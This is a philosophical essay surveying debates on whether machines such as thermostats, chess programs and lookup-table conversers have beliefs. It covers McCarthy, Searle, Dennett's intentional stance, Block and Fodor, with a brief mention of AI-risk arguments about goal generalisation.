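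| The machine does what it believes will achieve its goals | It calls for heat when it believes that the room is too cold |
| What it asserts is among its beliefs, unless it has a goal that involves lying | It sends the furnace only commands |
| It has beliefs about its own beliefs, where these help to describe it | It has none |
| B ascribes as few beliefs as will account for the machine, and they change as little as possible | It has no opinion on the weather or on who won the battle of Waterloo |

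The thermostat does well on the criteria partly because several of them require nothing of it. Even the action criterion applies only loosely. A person who turns on the heating because she is cold also believes that heating warms rooms, but under McCarthy's B the thermostat has no beliefs about what its signals do and doesn't even believe that the heat is on.

McCarthy thought a thermostat could believe a room was too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because the words belong to the observer's language. When his house was too hot upstairs, he wondered whether one thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or another mistakenly believed that the water was cold. The plumber found a stuck valve. McCarthy was willing to say that the controller had tried to turn off the hot water and couldn't, but not that it knew it couldn't, because nothing in it registered the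 failure.

A thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut is a harder case, because it no longer does anything to achieve its goal. McCarthy still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so would help someone repair it. He justified this on the grounds that people may describe the device as a broken temperature control system and not merely as a collection of parts. Repairers do talk this way, but "broken" refers to what somebody built the device to do, which its present state alone does not determine.

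### Why a stone has no beliefs

An observer could credit a stone with the belief that it should stay where it is, and the stone would act accordingly. McCarthy's last criterion, economy, rules this out. Suppose that every belief ascribed by B₁ is also ascribed by B₂, but not the other way round:

B₁(*s*, *p*) implies B₂(*s*, *p*) for every *s* and *p*.

When two tables of beliefs account for the same outputs and changes of state, McCarthy prefers the simpler one. A stone never acts or changes, so he would choose a table with no beliefs, which works as well as any other. A thermostat does act and change, and an empty table would not account for that.

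A machine's complexity has little to do with whether we can legitimately say it believes something. McCarthy pointed out that a car is more complicated than a thermostat, yet it is hard to think of anything a car believes.

### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle found it absurd to say that a thermostat has beliefs. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980), which introduced his Chinese room argument against machine understanding, he asked readers to take seriously the idea that "the hunk of metal on the wall" has beliefs just as their spouses and children do. Real beliefs, he wrote, can be strong or weak, nervous or secure, dogmatic or rational, and a thermostat's can be none of these. In his 1984 BBC lecture *Beer Cans & Meat Machines*, he recalled asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had, and McCarthy listed three: that the room was too hot, too cold or just right.

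Searle treated the thermostat as a counterexample to McCarthy's theory. He thought the study of the mind starts with certain facts, one of which is that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He openly asserted this without argument, but he also objected that a science of the mind should explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers. If thermostats have beliefs, then "the mind is everywhere" and the theory can't explain the difference. He added that the distinction has to lie in the things themselves, because otherwise an observer could decide that hurricanes have minds and people do not.

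McCarthy replied in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) that he had never said all machinery believes, and that telephones and light switches don't. Ascribing belief is useful only when someone's knowledge about a system "can best be expressed" by ascribing beliefs that meet the criteria. This is sometimes true of a thermostat. A parent can tell a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, and the child will know what to expect.

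McCarthy gave a fuller answer in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), where he proposed asking whether a machine has each particular mental quality instead of whether it has a mind. He argued that a definition of mind containing most human qualities would exclude every machine of the time and end the discussion. Thermostats still differ from people on this approach, because a thermostat has only three possible beliefs and one goal, and no beliefs about itself. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the number one and a stone to zero. Nobody would have invented numbers just to count sets with one member or none, but arithmetic works better when it includes both numbers.

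This answers the objection that minds would be everywhere, but it doesn't show that the thermostat's three states are beliefs. The number one counts as a number because it obeys the same laws of arithmetic as a thousand does, whereas the thermostat obeys hardly any of the laws of belief, since it draws no conclusions and can't hesitate.

In notes titled *Themes from John Searle* (1987), McCarthy also argued that a simple thermostat is continuous with more advanced systems. He imagined one that heats each room to suit whoever is in it. A parent might warn a child that if she carries Grandpa's pipe into her room, the system will think he has come with her and warm the room to his taste. In deference to Searle, McCarthy called the simple thermostat's states "weak" mental qualities, but added that he couldn't see a clear distinction between weak and genuine ones. However, a distinction can be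 real without being sharp, like the one between a few grains of sand and a heap.

McCarthy's 1979 test of legitimacy, that ascribing a belief to a machine must express "the same information" as ascribing it to a person, gives a mixed result for the thermostat. If a woman believes that her room is too cold, we can expect her to shut a window, find a sweater or complain, while if a thermostat believes it, we can expect it to signal the furnace. The two ascriptions share only a little information, so the thermostat passes only if "the same information" can mean a small part of it. In a later draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, McCarthy seems to require less. He writes that saying a dog wants to go out is useful partly because it corresponds "in an informative way" with similar statements about people, and the thermostat easily meets that standard.

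### Can a machine qualify too cheaply?

A recent theorem shows how little it takes to be open to interpretation as a believer. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that an observer can ascribe beliefs to any device that succeeds in keeping something within bounds. Take a thermostat that keeps a room between 19°C and 25°C. The observer picks a set *R* of combinations of device state and room state. Every combination in *R* must be acceptable, and once the device and room are in *R*, they must never leave it. When the device is in state *x*, the observer says that it believes the room is in one of the states that *R* pairs with *x*:

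ψ(*x*) = {*y* : (*x*, *y*) ∈ *R*}.

Because the pair never leaves *R*, these beliefs change sensibly. After each action and sensor reading, the device's new belief allows for every room state that a perfect reasoner starting from its old belief would consider possible.

The theorem applies even to a doorstop, which has only one state and therefore a single, possibly very complicated belief about its surroundings that never changes. Virgo and colleagues call this interpretation trivial and see no need to take it seriously. McCarthy's theory can explain why, since the doorstop's belief, like the stone's, accounts for no change or output and can be dropped for economy. McCarthy also held that ascribing a belief to a machine is informative only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from other states it might be in, or from the states of other machines. His criteria are therefore harder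 to meet than the theorem's conditions, but a thermostat still meets them.

### Rival sets of beliefs

The theorem also produces interpretations that compete with McCarthy's. In the one that Virgo and colleagues construct, a successful thermostat always believes that the room is acceptable, whereas McCarthy's thermostat believes at 21°C that the room is too cold. Both interpretations can be right if "acceptable" covers a wider range than "OK", but they attribute different beliefs and a different goal to the device. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the choice between interpretations depends on the observer or on something else outside the system, such as its designer's intention.

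McCarthy expected this to matter little in practice. Codebreakers almost never find two solutions to a cryptogram unless it is very short, and he thought radically different but equally good sets of beliefs would be just as rare for systems of practical interest. But a thermostat is like a very short cryptogram. McCarthy himself noticed that a second set of beliefs could describe it, one about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and he couldn't say which account was better.

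His rule for such cases was that a machine believes *p* only if it does so under every reasonably good account B of its beliefs. Suppose that the second account gives the thermostat the beliefs that the room is at 21°C and should be at 22°C. It obviously follows that the room is too cold, so both accounts include that belief and the thermostat keeps it. Looser criteria for a good account would admit more rival accounts, so fewer beliefs would appear in all of them. If the criteria were too easy to meet, a machine could be left with no beliefs at all.

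Goals are harder to pin down. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of a goal *R* and a planner *p*, which is whatever procedure turns the goal into action. Any behaviour fits any goal if the planner is strange enough. The obvious remedy is to choose the simplest pair, but they argue that this fails. For any planner *p*, they define a reversed planner, −*p*, that treats each goal as *p* would treat its opposite. Then

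(−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*),

so the opposite goal with the reversed planner produces exactly the same behaviour. Reversing both takes very little extra code, so the two pairs are about equally simple. On the reversed account, a thermostat wants the room to be uncomfortable and always does what serves that goal worst.

Simplicity alone can't rule out this account, but McCarthy also requires a machine to do what it believes will achieve its goals. That requirement is enough to rule the account out for the thermostat. It helps less with machines that make mistakes, because McCarthy asked only that behaviour be "somewhat rational". A booking program that sells its last seats cheaply may want full planes, or it may want revenue and misjudge demand. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer can't tell such explanations apart without assumptions about goals or planning, which no amount of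 observed behaviour can supply.

Their result also weakens one of McCarthy's reasons for confidence. He argued that if good rival accounts were common, people would notice ambiguities they couldn't resolve in what they ascribe to their acquaintances. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that these people share the assumptions needed to judge this. Agreement about acquaintances may then reflect how alike the observers are, which is less reassuring when they are describing a machine built quite differently from themselves.

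Some programs store sentences in memory and reason from them. McCarthy wrote that he would be "somewhat embarrassed" if his definition supported two entirely different sets of beliefs equally well for such a program. A programmer could point to the stored sentences to show which set was right. But none of McCarthy's seven criteria gives stored sentences special weight, and he had said that a machine can have beliefs without storing sentences.

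## Is a system a believer if treating it as one predicts what it does?

Daniel Dennett agreed with McCarthy that a machine can have beliefs without storing sentences, and he made successful prediction the test of whether it has them. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked how someone playing chess against a computer could work out its next move, and he described three strategies, which he called stances.

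### Three ways to predict a chess computer

A player who takes the physical stance predicts the computer's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, she could trace the electricity through every circuit until the computer printed its move, but there are far too many variables for anyone to do this. People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, such as when they predict that a computer won't reply because it isn't plugged in.

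If she has a copy of the program, she can take the design stance instead. She works through the program's instructions, assumes that every part does its job, and predicts the computer's move without knowing anything about the circuits. People do much the same when they expect an alarm clock to ring at the hour they set, and both kinds of prediction fail when a part breaks.

Dennett wrote that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict by reasoning from the design. An opponent's best hope was to take the intentional stance, which means assuming that the machine works as designed and that the design is good, so that it will choose the most rational move. The opponent then works out what that move would be, given the computer's goals, constraints and information.

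Suppose a chess player leaves a knight where her computer opponent can capture it, but the capture would lose the computer a rook two moves later. She assumes that the computer's goal is checkmate, that it tries to win pieces and avoid losing them as a means to that goal, and that it values a rook more than a knight. The constraints are the rules of chess and the current position. If the computer has the information that the capture would lose a rook, the rational choice is to leave the knight alone, so she predicts that it will. If she thinks the program looks only one move ahead, she should predict that it will take the knight.

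The method often narrows the possible moves without picking out a single one. It can also fail because of a short circuit or a flaw in the program, or because the player isn't good enough at chess to find the best move herself.

Dennett thought it was a small step from ascribing information and goals to a chess-playing computer to ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A man who owns the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* but knows no English possesses the information in it only in a weak sense. The computer must possess its information in a stronger sense, because it uses it to choose moves. In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour someone can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, but he did not claim that the computer really has beliefs. Someone playing against the computer would make the same predictions if she called what she ascribed "belief-analogues"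 or "Intentional whatnots".

### From useful to true

Ten years later, Dennett (1981) made a much stronger claim in *True Believers*, that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On this view, having beliefs is just being reliably predictable in this way. To believe a particular proposition, such as that a flight is full, is to be a system whose behaviour is best predicted by an interpretation that includes that belief.

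An interpreter must ascribe the beliefs and desires that the system ought to have. The beliefs are mostly truths that matter to its interests and that it could have learned from experience. The desires, for people, start with things like survival, food and comfort. She begins by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate when the evidence requires it. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as a lie from a normally honest friend. These rules exclude Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse thermostat, but only by assuming that a system is rational.

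Dennett himself considered the objection that this test would make a lectern a believer. If the lectern in his lecture room were rational, believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, it would stay put, as it does. Dennett replied that the intentional stance does not help anyone predict the lectern, because everyone already knew it would do nothing and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. The stance does help against a chess computer, because an opponent has no other practical way to predict its moves. McCarthy had excluded his stone on similar grounds.

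This reply seems to make belief depend on who is watching. An engineer can predict what a thermostat does without mentioning beliefs, and Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who could likewise predict everything human beings do from the movements of particles. People would then apparently be believers to one another but not to the Martians.

Dennett answered that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. But the broker could have placed the same order with countless other movements, and the market would have responded the same way. The Martians would not see what all those possible movements have in common.

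Dennett also imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone and learn that someone dear to her will be home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian predicts this too, but only after calculating details such as how the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian. Dennett concluded that people can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but that how well it would work is an objective fact.

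By this standard, a thermostat has very thin beliefs. Its control mechanism could regulate the water level in a tank equally well, so there is little reason to say that its states are about heat. Dennett imagined adding an eye that recognises shivering people, enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do, until in practice only one interpretation of its states fits. Dennett saw no "magic moment" at which real representation of the world begins.

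Jonathan Bennett, a sympathetic critic, thought that Dennett should not have attributed beliefs to thermostats. He proposed in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. He explains in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that one mechanism accounts for everything a thermostat does. Its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, and we can explain this without saying that its goal is 68 degrees. The stockbroker easily meets Bennett's condition, because she could place her order by telephone, by letter or through an assistant. Dennett could adopt the condition with little change to his view, since the Martian argument already relies on cases like hers.

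### What makes a pattern real

Dennett's answer to the Martians assumes that there is a pattern for them to miss. *Real Patterns* (Dennett 1991) proposed a way to tell whether a pattern is there. Dennett used one program to print six frames of 900 dots each. For each frame, the program printed ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones to form five black bars. It also added random errors, or noise, at a different rate in most of the frames.

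One way to send someone a frame is to list every dot as black or white. This takes 900 bits (a bit is a single yes-or-no choice) and works for any frame, however disorderly. Another way is to send the rule for the bars and identify the exceptions. Dennett borrowed the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description that uses it is shorter than the list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

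The table gives Dennett's noise rates and shows how they affect the length of the description. If each dot has an independent chance *n* of being wrong, then on average the shortest code for the exceptions takes

900 × [−*n* log₂ *n* − (1 − *n*) log₂(1 − *n*)] bits.

| Frame | Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits needed for the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 |
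| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 |

The sender also needs some bits to state the rule. In frame D the total is still far below 900. In frame E the rule shortens the message only if stating it takes fewer than 77 bits. In frame F the exceptions alone take as much space as the full list, so stating the rule makes the message longer. Although the same program printed frame F, the bars are no longer there.

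This test doesn't depend on what anyone notices. If someone converted frame B into a string of digits and letters, the string would look random to most people, but the short description would still exist.

A pattern that often gives the wrong answer can still be worth using. Dennett imagined two gamblers, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot. If Jones follows the simple bar rule in a series as noisy as frame E and places a hundred £1 bets at even odds, he wins about 67 and loses 33, which leaves him £34 ahead. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise and is wrong only 5% of the time, so a hundred bets leave him £90 ahead. Brown tells Jones that the bar pattern is a mere appearance. But if the more accurate method takes so much work that Jones can place three bets for each of Brown's, Jones makes £102 while Brown makes £90. Dennett concludes that both patterns are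 real, and that choosing between them means trading accuracy against effort.

He thought that folk psychology, like Jones's method, leads to some mistakes but saves an enormous amount of work. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when someone throws a brick at him, but nobody could do so by tracing the light from the brick to his eyes and the signals through his nerves.

### A chess player made of squares

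Dennett used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Horton Conway, to show how such a pattern can exist in a world with very simple physics. The game has a grid of squares, each either on or off. At every step, each square follows one rule based on its eight neighbours. If exactly two are on, the square stays as it is. If exactly three are on, it will be on at the next step. Otherwise it will be off. Anyone who applies this rule patiently can predict the whole grid's future without error.

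Some arrangements behave like objects. A "glider" is a group of five squares whose shape reappears a little further along the diagonal every four steps. An "eater" can destroy a glider in four steps and then return to its original shape. People who know about gliders and eaters can predict much of what will happen without calculating each square, although stray debris sometimes makes their predictions wrong.

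In principle, one could build a general-purpose computer out of these pieces. Dennett drew on a book about Life by William Poundstone, who calculated that a self-reproducing version would cover about 10¹³ squares. If each square were a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. Such a computer could play chess. An observer who worked out how the squares represented chess moves could take the intentional stance, find White's best move, and so predict what trillions of squares would do over hundreds of thousands of steps. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or debris might damage it.

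The example is a good reply to anyone who thinks a complete physical explanation leaves no room for beliefs. In Life, one rule fully determines what every square does, yet an observer can still find the chess-playing pattern. But the example won't persuade someone who denies that ordinary chess computers have beliefs, since the Life computer only runs the same kind of program.

### Realism or useful fiction?

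Instrumentalists about belief think that the word "belief" is a tool for making predictions and need not refer to anything real. Dennett's early work often sounds instrumentalist. He once described beliefs as "idealized fictions" that people use to predict and explain actions, though he later called his use of the label "instrumentalism" a tactical error.

By 1991 Dennett was comparing beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but the chair tips over if that point moves beyond its legs. He contrasted this with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost, which is just as precisely defined but has no use. He thought centres of gravity deserve to count as real because they help to describe real forces, and beliefs because they describe real patterns in behaviour.

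Dennett called this position mild realism and placed it among several rivals. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs are real only if the brain contains a matching pattern of sentence-like structures. Dennett agreed that such structures could explain why people are predictable, but thought that orderly behaviour might also emerge from many small processes, none of which resembles a belief, much as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

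Richard Rorty thought that the pattern exists only to the people who see it. Dennett replied that this would make folk psychology no better than astrology. Astrologers also see elaborate patterns, he said, but people have got rich only by selling those patterns to others, not by betting on them.

Paul Churchland, an eliminativist, expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop thinking that beliefs exist. Dennett allowed that this could happen, but said a more accurate theory might take too much calculation to replace the old one. An eliminativist could answer that false theories often predict well too. Astronomers made good predictions with the celestial spheres, yet nobody now thinks the spheres were even mildly real. The best reply is probably that the planets' regular movements were real, even though the spheres that supposedly caused them were not. On Dennett's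 view, a belief is part of the pattern in behaviour, not a hidden object behind it.

Dennett ended *Real Patterns* by declining to call his view realism or instrumentalism, because he found the view clearer than either label. Millhouse (2021) finds Dennett's commitment to realism unclear and suggests a stricter test: a pattern is well instantiated in a physical system only if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. This would exclude fanciful readings, such as a chess game that someone finds in the swirls of a bowl of soup using an enormous codebook.

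### When two interpreters both succeed

Dennett disagreed with some other realists about cases in which two interpretations work equally well. He imagined that Brown and Jones each have a detailed account of what a woman called Ella believes and wants. The accounts agree on most things but sometimes lead to different predictions. When the predictions differ, each man is sometimes right, and neither can learn from his failures how to improve.

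One day Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and Brown is right. Jones need not accept this as decisive evidence for Brown's account, because he always expected to be wrong sometimes. He can treat this failure as Brown treated his own when he wrongly predicted what Ella would order for dinner. Dennett thought that if their overall records are equally good, there may be no further fact about which account describes her real beliefs.

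Donald Davidson, who also tied belief to interpretation, compared such accounts to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thought this comparison made the disagreement look too harmless. The choice of scale never changes a prediction about whether a pond will freeze, but Brown and Jones may bet on opposite outcomes.

In *True Believers*, Dennett had agreed with McCarthy that radically different interpretations of something as complex as a human being are hardly ever equally good. Ella's case requires only interpretations that differ locally, which could be more common. McCarthy's rule that a machine believes only what every reasonably good account ascribes to it would keep most of her beliefs and drop the disputed ones. But there seems to be a fact about whether Ella intended to die, and many people will find it hard to accept that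 there might not be one. They have a reason to prefer a theory that identifies beliefs with particular inner states.

### Can the theory allow for mistakes?

Stephen Stich argues that a theory based on rationality can't describe ordinary human error. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (reprinted in 2011), he gives the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who hands back two cents too little. Dennett had written that when a prediction fails, people revise their view of what someone knows or wants before they question his rationality. Stich replies that a customer would assume the boy isn't very good at sums, not that he thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat her.

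In another of Stich's examples, a safety engineer fails to prevent an explosion, although his data logically implied an equation that would have warned him. Nobody could have known this at the time, because the proof depended on a theorem that a mathematician discovered six months later. The engineer's defence is that he didn't believe the equation. But a perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so if he were one, he would have believed the equation and would have no defence.

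One of two possible replies Stich finds in Dennett's work is that real irrationality is rare, because evolution favours creatures with true beliefs and good habits of reasoning. Stich objects that evolution favours whatever helps creatures survive. An animal that falls ill after one meal and then avoids all similar food may acquire many false beliefs and live longer because of them.

The other reply is to start with an ideally rational agent and then allow for particular weaknesses, such as forgetfulness. Dennett was wary of this at first. He compared setting a permitted level of error to adding a rule to chess that allows a set number of illegal moves. He later accepted that people use what they have learned about human weakness to correct their predictions, but insisted that they add this knowledge to a basic framework of rationality.

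Stich prefers this second reply but sees no need for the ideal. He thinks people compare others with themselves, and so easily understand mistakes they might make themselves. But they are baffled by a worker who sees a red light, remembers that it means he must evacuate the building, and says it didn't occur to him to leave.

*Real Patterns* gives Dennett a better answer than either of these. If rationality is like the rule for the bars, the boy's mistake is like a dot of the wrong colour, and a few such dots don't destroy the pattern. This works well for occasional slips but less well when most people make the same mistake in a reasoning puzzle, because an interpreter who expected that mistake would predict them better. By Dennett's own standard, the best interpretation of human beings would then include some regular irrationality. He can still say that a system must be fairly rational for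 anyone to predict it from its beliefs at all.

If Stich is right, people will struggle to attribute beliefs to a machine whose mistakes are unlike their own, even if it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

### Can usefulness to an observer make something a mental fact?

Another common objection is that Dennett has the explanation backwards. Electrons are useful in explanations because they exist, not the other way around. Similarly, a woman who thinks she has left the oven on seems to think so whether or not anyone could benefit from attributing that belief to her.

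Dennett can agree about the woman. On his view, an observer discovers the pattern by making successful predictions, but the pattern would exist without the observer. He also thought such patterns have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and what passers-by come to believe when they see it predicts the crowd's size better than the colour of the lettering does. He argued that if changing what people believe reliably changes what they do, beliefs are causes in the ordinary scientific sense.

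Stich presses the objection with one of Dennett's own examples. Dennett had conceded that if we learned that some "people" were organic puppets that Martians controlled remotely, this would upset our view of them as believers. Yet we could predict the puppets' behavior as well as before. Stich infers that the kind of belief that matters for moral responsibility is more than a convenience for prediction.

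A defender of Dennett might say that the predictions succeed because the Martians have beliefs, and the puppet is only their instrument. This is plausible, but it means that predictability alone doesn't settle which system has the beliefs. We also have to know what produces the behaviour. A machine that looked up each of its replies in a vast table would raise a similar problem without any Martians.

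### Prediction in new situations

AI safety researchers have a more practical reason to ask where behaviour comes from. In *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, jbkjr (2021) recommended that they stop debating whether an AI system is really an agent and ask how much sense it makes to treat it as one. Rohin Shah replied in a comment that this isn't enough to support arguments about AI risk. Those arguments predict that a system will pursue a goal in circumstances nobody has yet observed, and that human extinction will result. A system's past behaviour may fit the goal, but that doesn't explain why the system would keep pursuing it in such different circumstances. Shah thought the explanation had to come from elsewhere, such as the system's inner workings, the way its training shapes it, or trends across many systems.

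jbkjr answered that researchers could require an interpretation to predict behaviour in new situations as well as familiar ones. He accepted that this would take further assumptions about how the system works, but thought the intentional stance still explained what people mean by an agent.

Dennett had made a similar concession in 1971. He wrote that a theorist who describes something in the brain as a message takes out "a loan of intelligence" and must repay it by explaining the mechanism that reads the message. Saying that a computer makes a move because it wants to win likewise takes for granted its ability to find good moves. In *True Believers* he gave two explanations of why the intentional stance works. The first is that evolution or an engineer designed the system to behave rationally. This gives us reason to expect the stance to keep working in conditions like those that shaped the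 design, but much less reason to expect it to work elsewhere. The second is a description of the machinery, which is easy to give for a thermostat but which nobody could yet give for a human brain.

Suppose a booking program has kept its last ten seats for full-fare passengers for years. It might do this because it estimates which sales will bring in the most money, or because a programmer set it to hold back ten seats on every flight. An observer could predict either program by saying that it wants to maximise revenue. If the airline then buys a plane with only ten seats, a program that estimates revenue may sell some of them cheaply when full-fare demand is low, while a program with the fixed rule will refuse every cheap booking, so the plane may fly empty. On Dennett's theory, the program with the fixed rule never wanted to maximise revenue if predicting it that way would fail in enough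 cases like this. Someone could have discovered this by reading the code, but not from the sales records of the larger planes.

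## Does it matter what goes on inside the machine?

In the theory Dennett set out in *True Believers*, a program's code matters as a guide to what the program would do in situations nobody has tried. On this theory, two systems that would behave alike in every possible situation have the same beliefs, however differently they work. Ned Block tried to refute this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) by describing a machine that could answer whatever anyone typed as sensibly as a person would, yet would have "the intelligence of a toaster".

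### A machine that looks up its answers

Block imagines programmers who want a machine to pass an hour-long version of Turing's typed test. People can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite. The programmers list every conversation in which the second speaker always replies sensibly and store the list in the machine. To keep the replies in character, they might choose what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

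When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far and prints the fourth. It does nothing else, so if the judge asks whether Bertha is older than her sister, the machine prints a sensible reply without comparing any ages.

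The intentional stance would work very well here, because an observer who credited the machine with Aunt Bertha's beliefs could predict what it would say about her sister, her neighbours and the price of fish. But Block thought that the machine had no mental states and that the intelligence it displayed was the programmers'. If it made a good pun, one of them had thought of the pun first. He compared it to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and looks like a genius, but only copies each one's moves against the other.

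Block thought that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own even though people built it, much as people have their own intelligence even if they owe it to their parents' efforts. He also imagined Martians who behave just like human beings but process information differently, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent. His own machine is not intelligent because its processing is so elementary, and this would be just as true if its table had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

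Christopher Peacocke's *Sense and Content* (1983) adds a body to the example. Something that looks like a human being walks about and talks, but a computer on Mars controls its movements by radio. The computer stores an enormous list of what a typical person with a given history would do in response to each stimulus. One can say that the beliefs belong to the Martians in the case of Dennett's Martian puppets, but Peacocke's case has no operator with beliefs, only a computer looking up entries.

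### How big is the table?

Suppose that a conversation lasts for only 100 words, which is less than a minute of speech, and that each word comes from a vocabulary of 20,000. The number of possible strings is

20,000¹⁰⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ × 10⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴³⁰.

Most of the roughly 10⁴³⁰ possible strings of 100 words are gibberish, but if only one in 10²⁰⁰ made sense, 10²³⁰ would remain. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. The programmers could save space by storing a single reply to each thing the judge might type, but if the judge types 50 of the 100 words, they would still need to prepare for about 10²¹⁵ possibilities. Block's own estimate for a full hour was 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations.

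No one could build such a machine. *Understanding AI* (2024) cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott's argument that the table grows too fast for the machine to be more than a logical possibility. Block answered that he needed only a logical possibility, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. One coherent counterexample refutes such a claim, even if it is physically impossible to build.

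Block's lookup table is a good objection to the view that having beliefs is just behaving in certain ways. It works less well against the weaker claim that a long, sensible conversation is good evidence of belief, since no table will ever produce one. Smaller cheats are a bigger problem for that claim. Block suggested combining a modest table with tricks like those of ELIZA, the imitation psychotherapist. He thought this hybrid might do as well in a long test as most people, who would get bored and stop listening.

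Dennett heard an early version of Block's paper in 1978 and proposed an amendment. Sensible replies would count as a sign of intelligence only if the system produced them without an exponential explosion, in which each extra step of the conversation multiplies the resources required. Block replied that this gives up the original position, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. He also found the condition unclear. Human brains may only postpone the explosion, so they may fail if the system has to avoid it, but if postponing it is enough, a cleverly shortened table might pass too.

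Block is right that Dennett made a concession, but the concession is small, because it still allows any mechanism that fits into a real machine. It also suits Dennett's later account of patterns. Block's machine is like someone who sends a picture by listing every dot. A brain doesn't have room for such a list, so it must use something more like the rule for the bars. But both produce the same pattern of behaviour, so *Real Patterns* alone doesn't explain why Block's machine should not count.

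Michael Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, argues that a system can have beliefs even if it only looks up its responses in a table. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's brain with a radio link to a computer running a gigantic set of spreadsheets. For each pattern of signals from the senses, a row gives the signals to send to the muscles and the number of the next sheet to open. Pelczar thinks this system believes whatever the original person would have believed. The table is extremely inefficient, but he sees no reason why that should stop the system from thinking, since people would still think if their brains needed far more energy than they do.

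Pelczar's main argument is that beliefs are whatever is primarily responsible for the behaviour that people take as evidence of belief. In a brain, he says, this is the way its outputs depend on its inputs, and the wiring in between matters only because it produces that dependence. A critic can reply that beliefs help explain why the outputs depend on the inputs as they do. Pelczar anticipates this reply and challenges his opponents to show why belief needs anything more than the dependence itself.

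### Fodor's inner sentences

Jerry Fodor offered an answer to that challenge in *Methodological Solipsism Considered as a Research Strategy in Cognitive Psychology* (1980). In his view, a mental state consists of a representation and a relation to it. Someone who believes that a flight is full and someone who fears that it is full have the same representation, but their minds use it differently. Fodor thought that these representations form a "language of thought", in which thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts that keep the same meaning in other thoughts. This would explain why anyone who can think that Ann loves Bob can also think that Bob loves Ann.

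It would also explain how a physical process can follow an argument. Suppose a booking program stores two sentences, "Flight 12 is full" and "If flight 12 is full, offer flight 14". A simple routine can match the first sentence with the condition in the second and produce "Offer flight 14". The routine responds only to the shapes of the symbols, but because those shapes reflect the logical structure of the sentences, the stored sentences both cause the offer and give a reason for it.

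Block's table has no single entry recording whether flight 12 is full. If the flight filled up, the programmers would have to change every stored conversation in which that made a difference. Pelczar objects that nobody who looks inside a human brain sees sentences either. That is true, but a computer may be storing thousands of sentences that nobody would see by looking at its memory chips.

### The queen that comes out early

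Dennett doubted that beliefs need inner sentences. In a review of Fodor's work that he reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1978), he recalled that the designer of a chess program had criticised a rival program by saying it "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark helped predict the program's play, and Dennett took it to be true, although no part of the program contained a statement to that effect.

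This could happen if the program scores a position partly by counting the squares its pieces can reach. A queen in the open can reach many squares, so bringing it out raises the score. A programmer who searched the code for a rule about the queen would find only the rule for counting squares.

Fodor replied in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a system must represent the things it thinks about but need not represent the rules by which it thinks. The chess program represents positions and moves. Its tendency to move its queen early results from how it handles those representations, so Fodor can call the tendency a habit rather than a belief.

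The distinction is reasonable, but it is hard to apply to people. Most people believe that trout don't wear shoes, though they have probably never thought about it. Fodor can say that they work it out from their other beliefs as soon as the question arises. The chess program can't work out that it should move its queen early, or give up the idea after losing ten games that way. We would have much better reason to say that a program had the belief if it could do both, even if it stored no sentence about queens until someone asked.

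### Could a neural network show that there are no beliefs?

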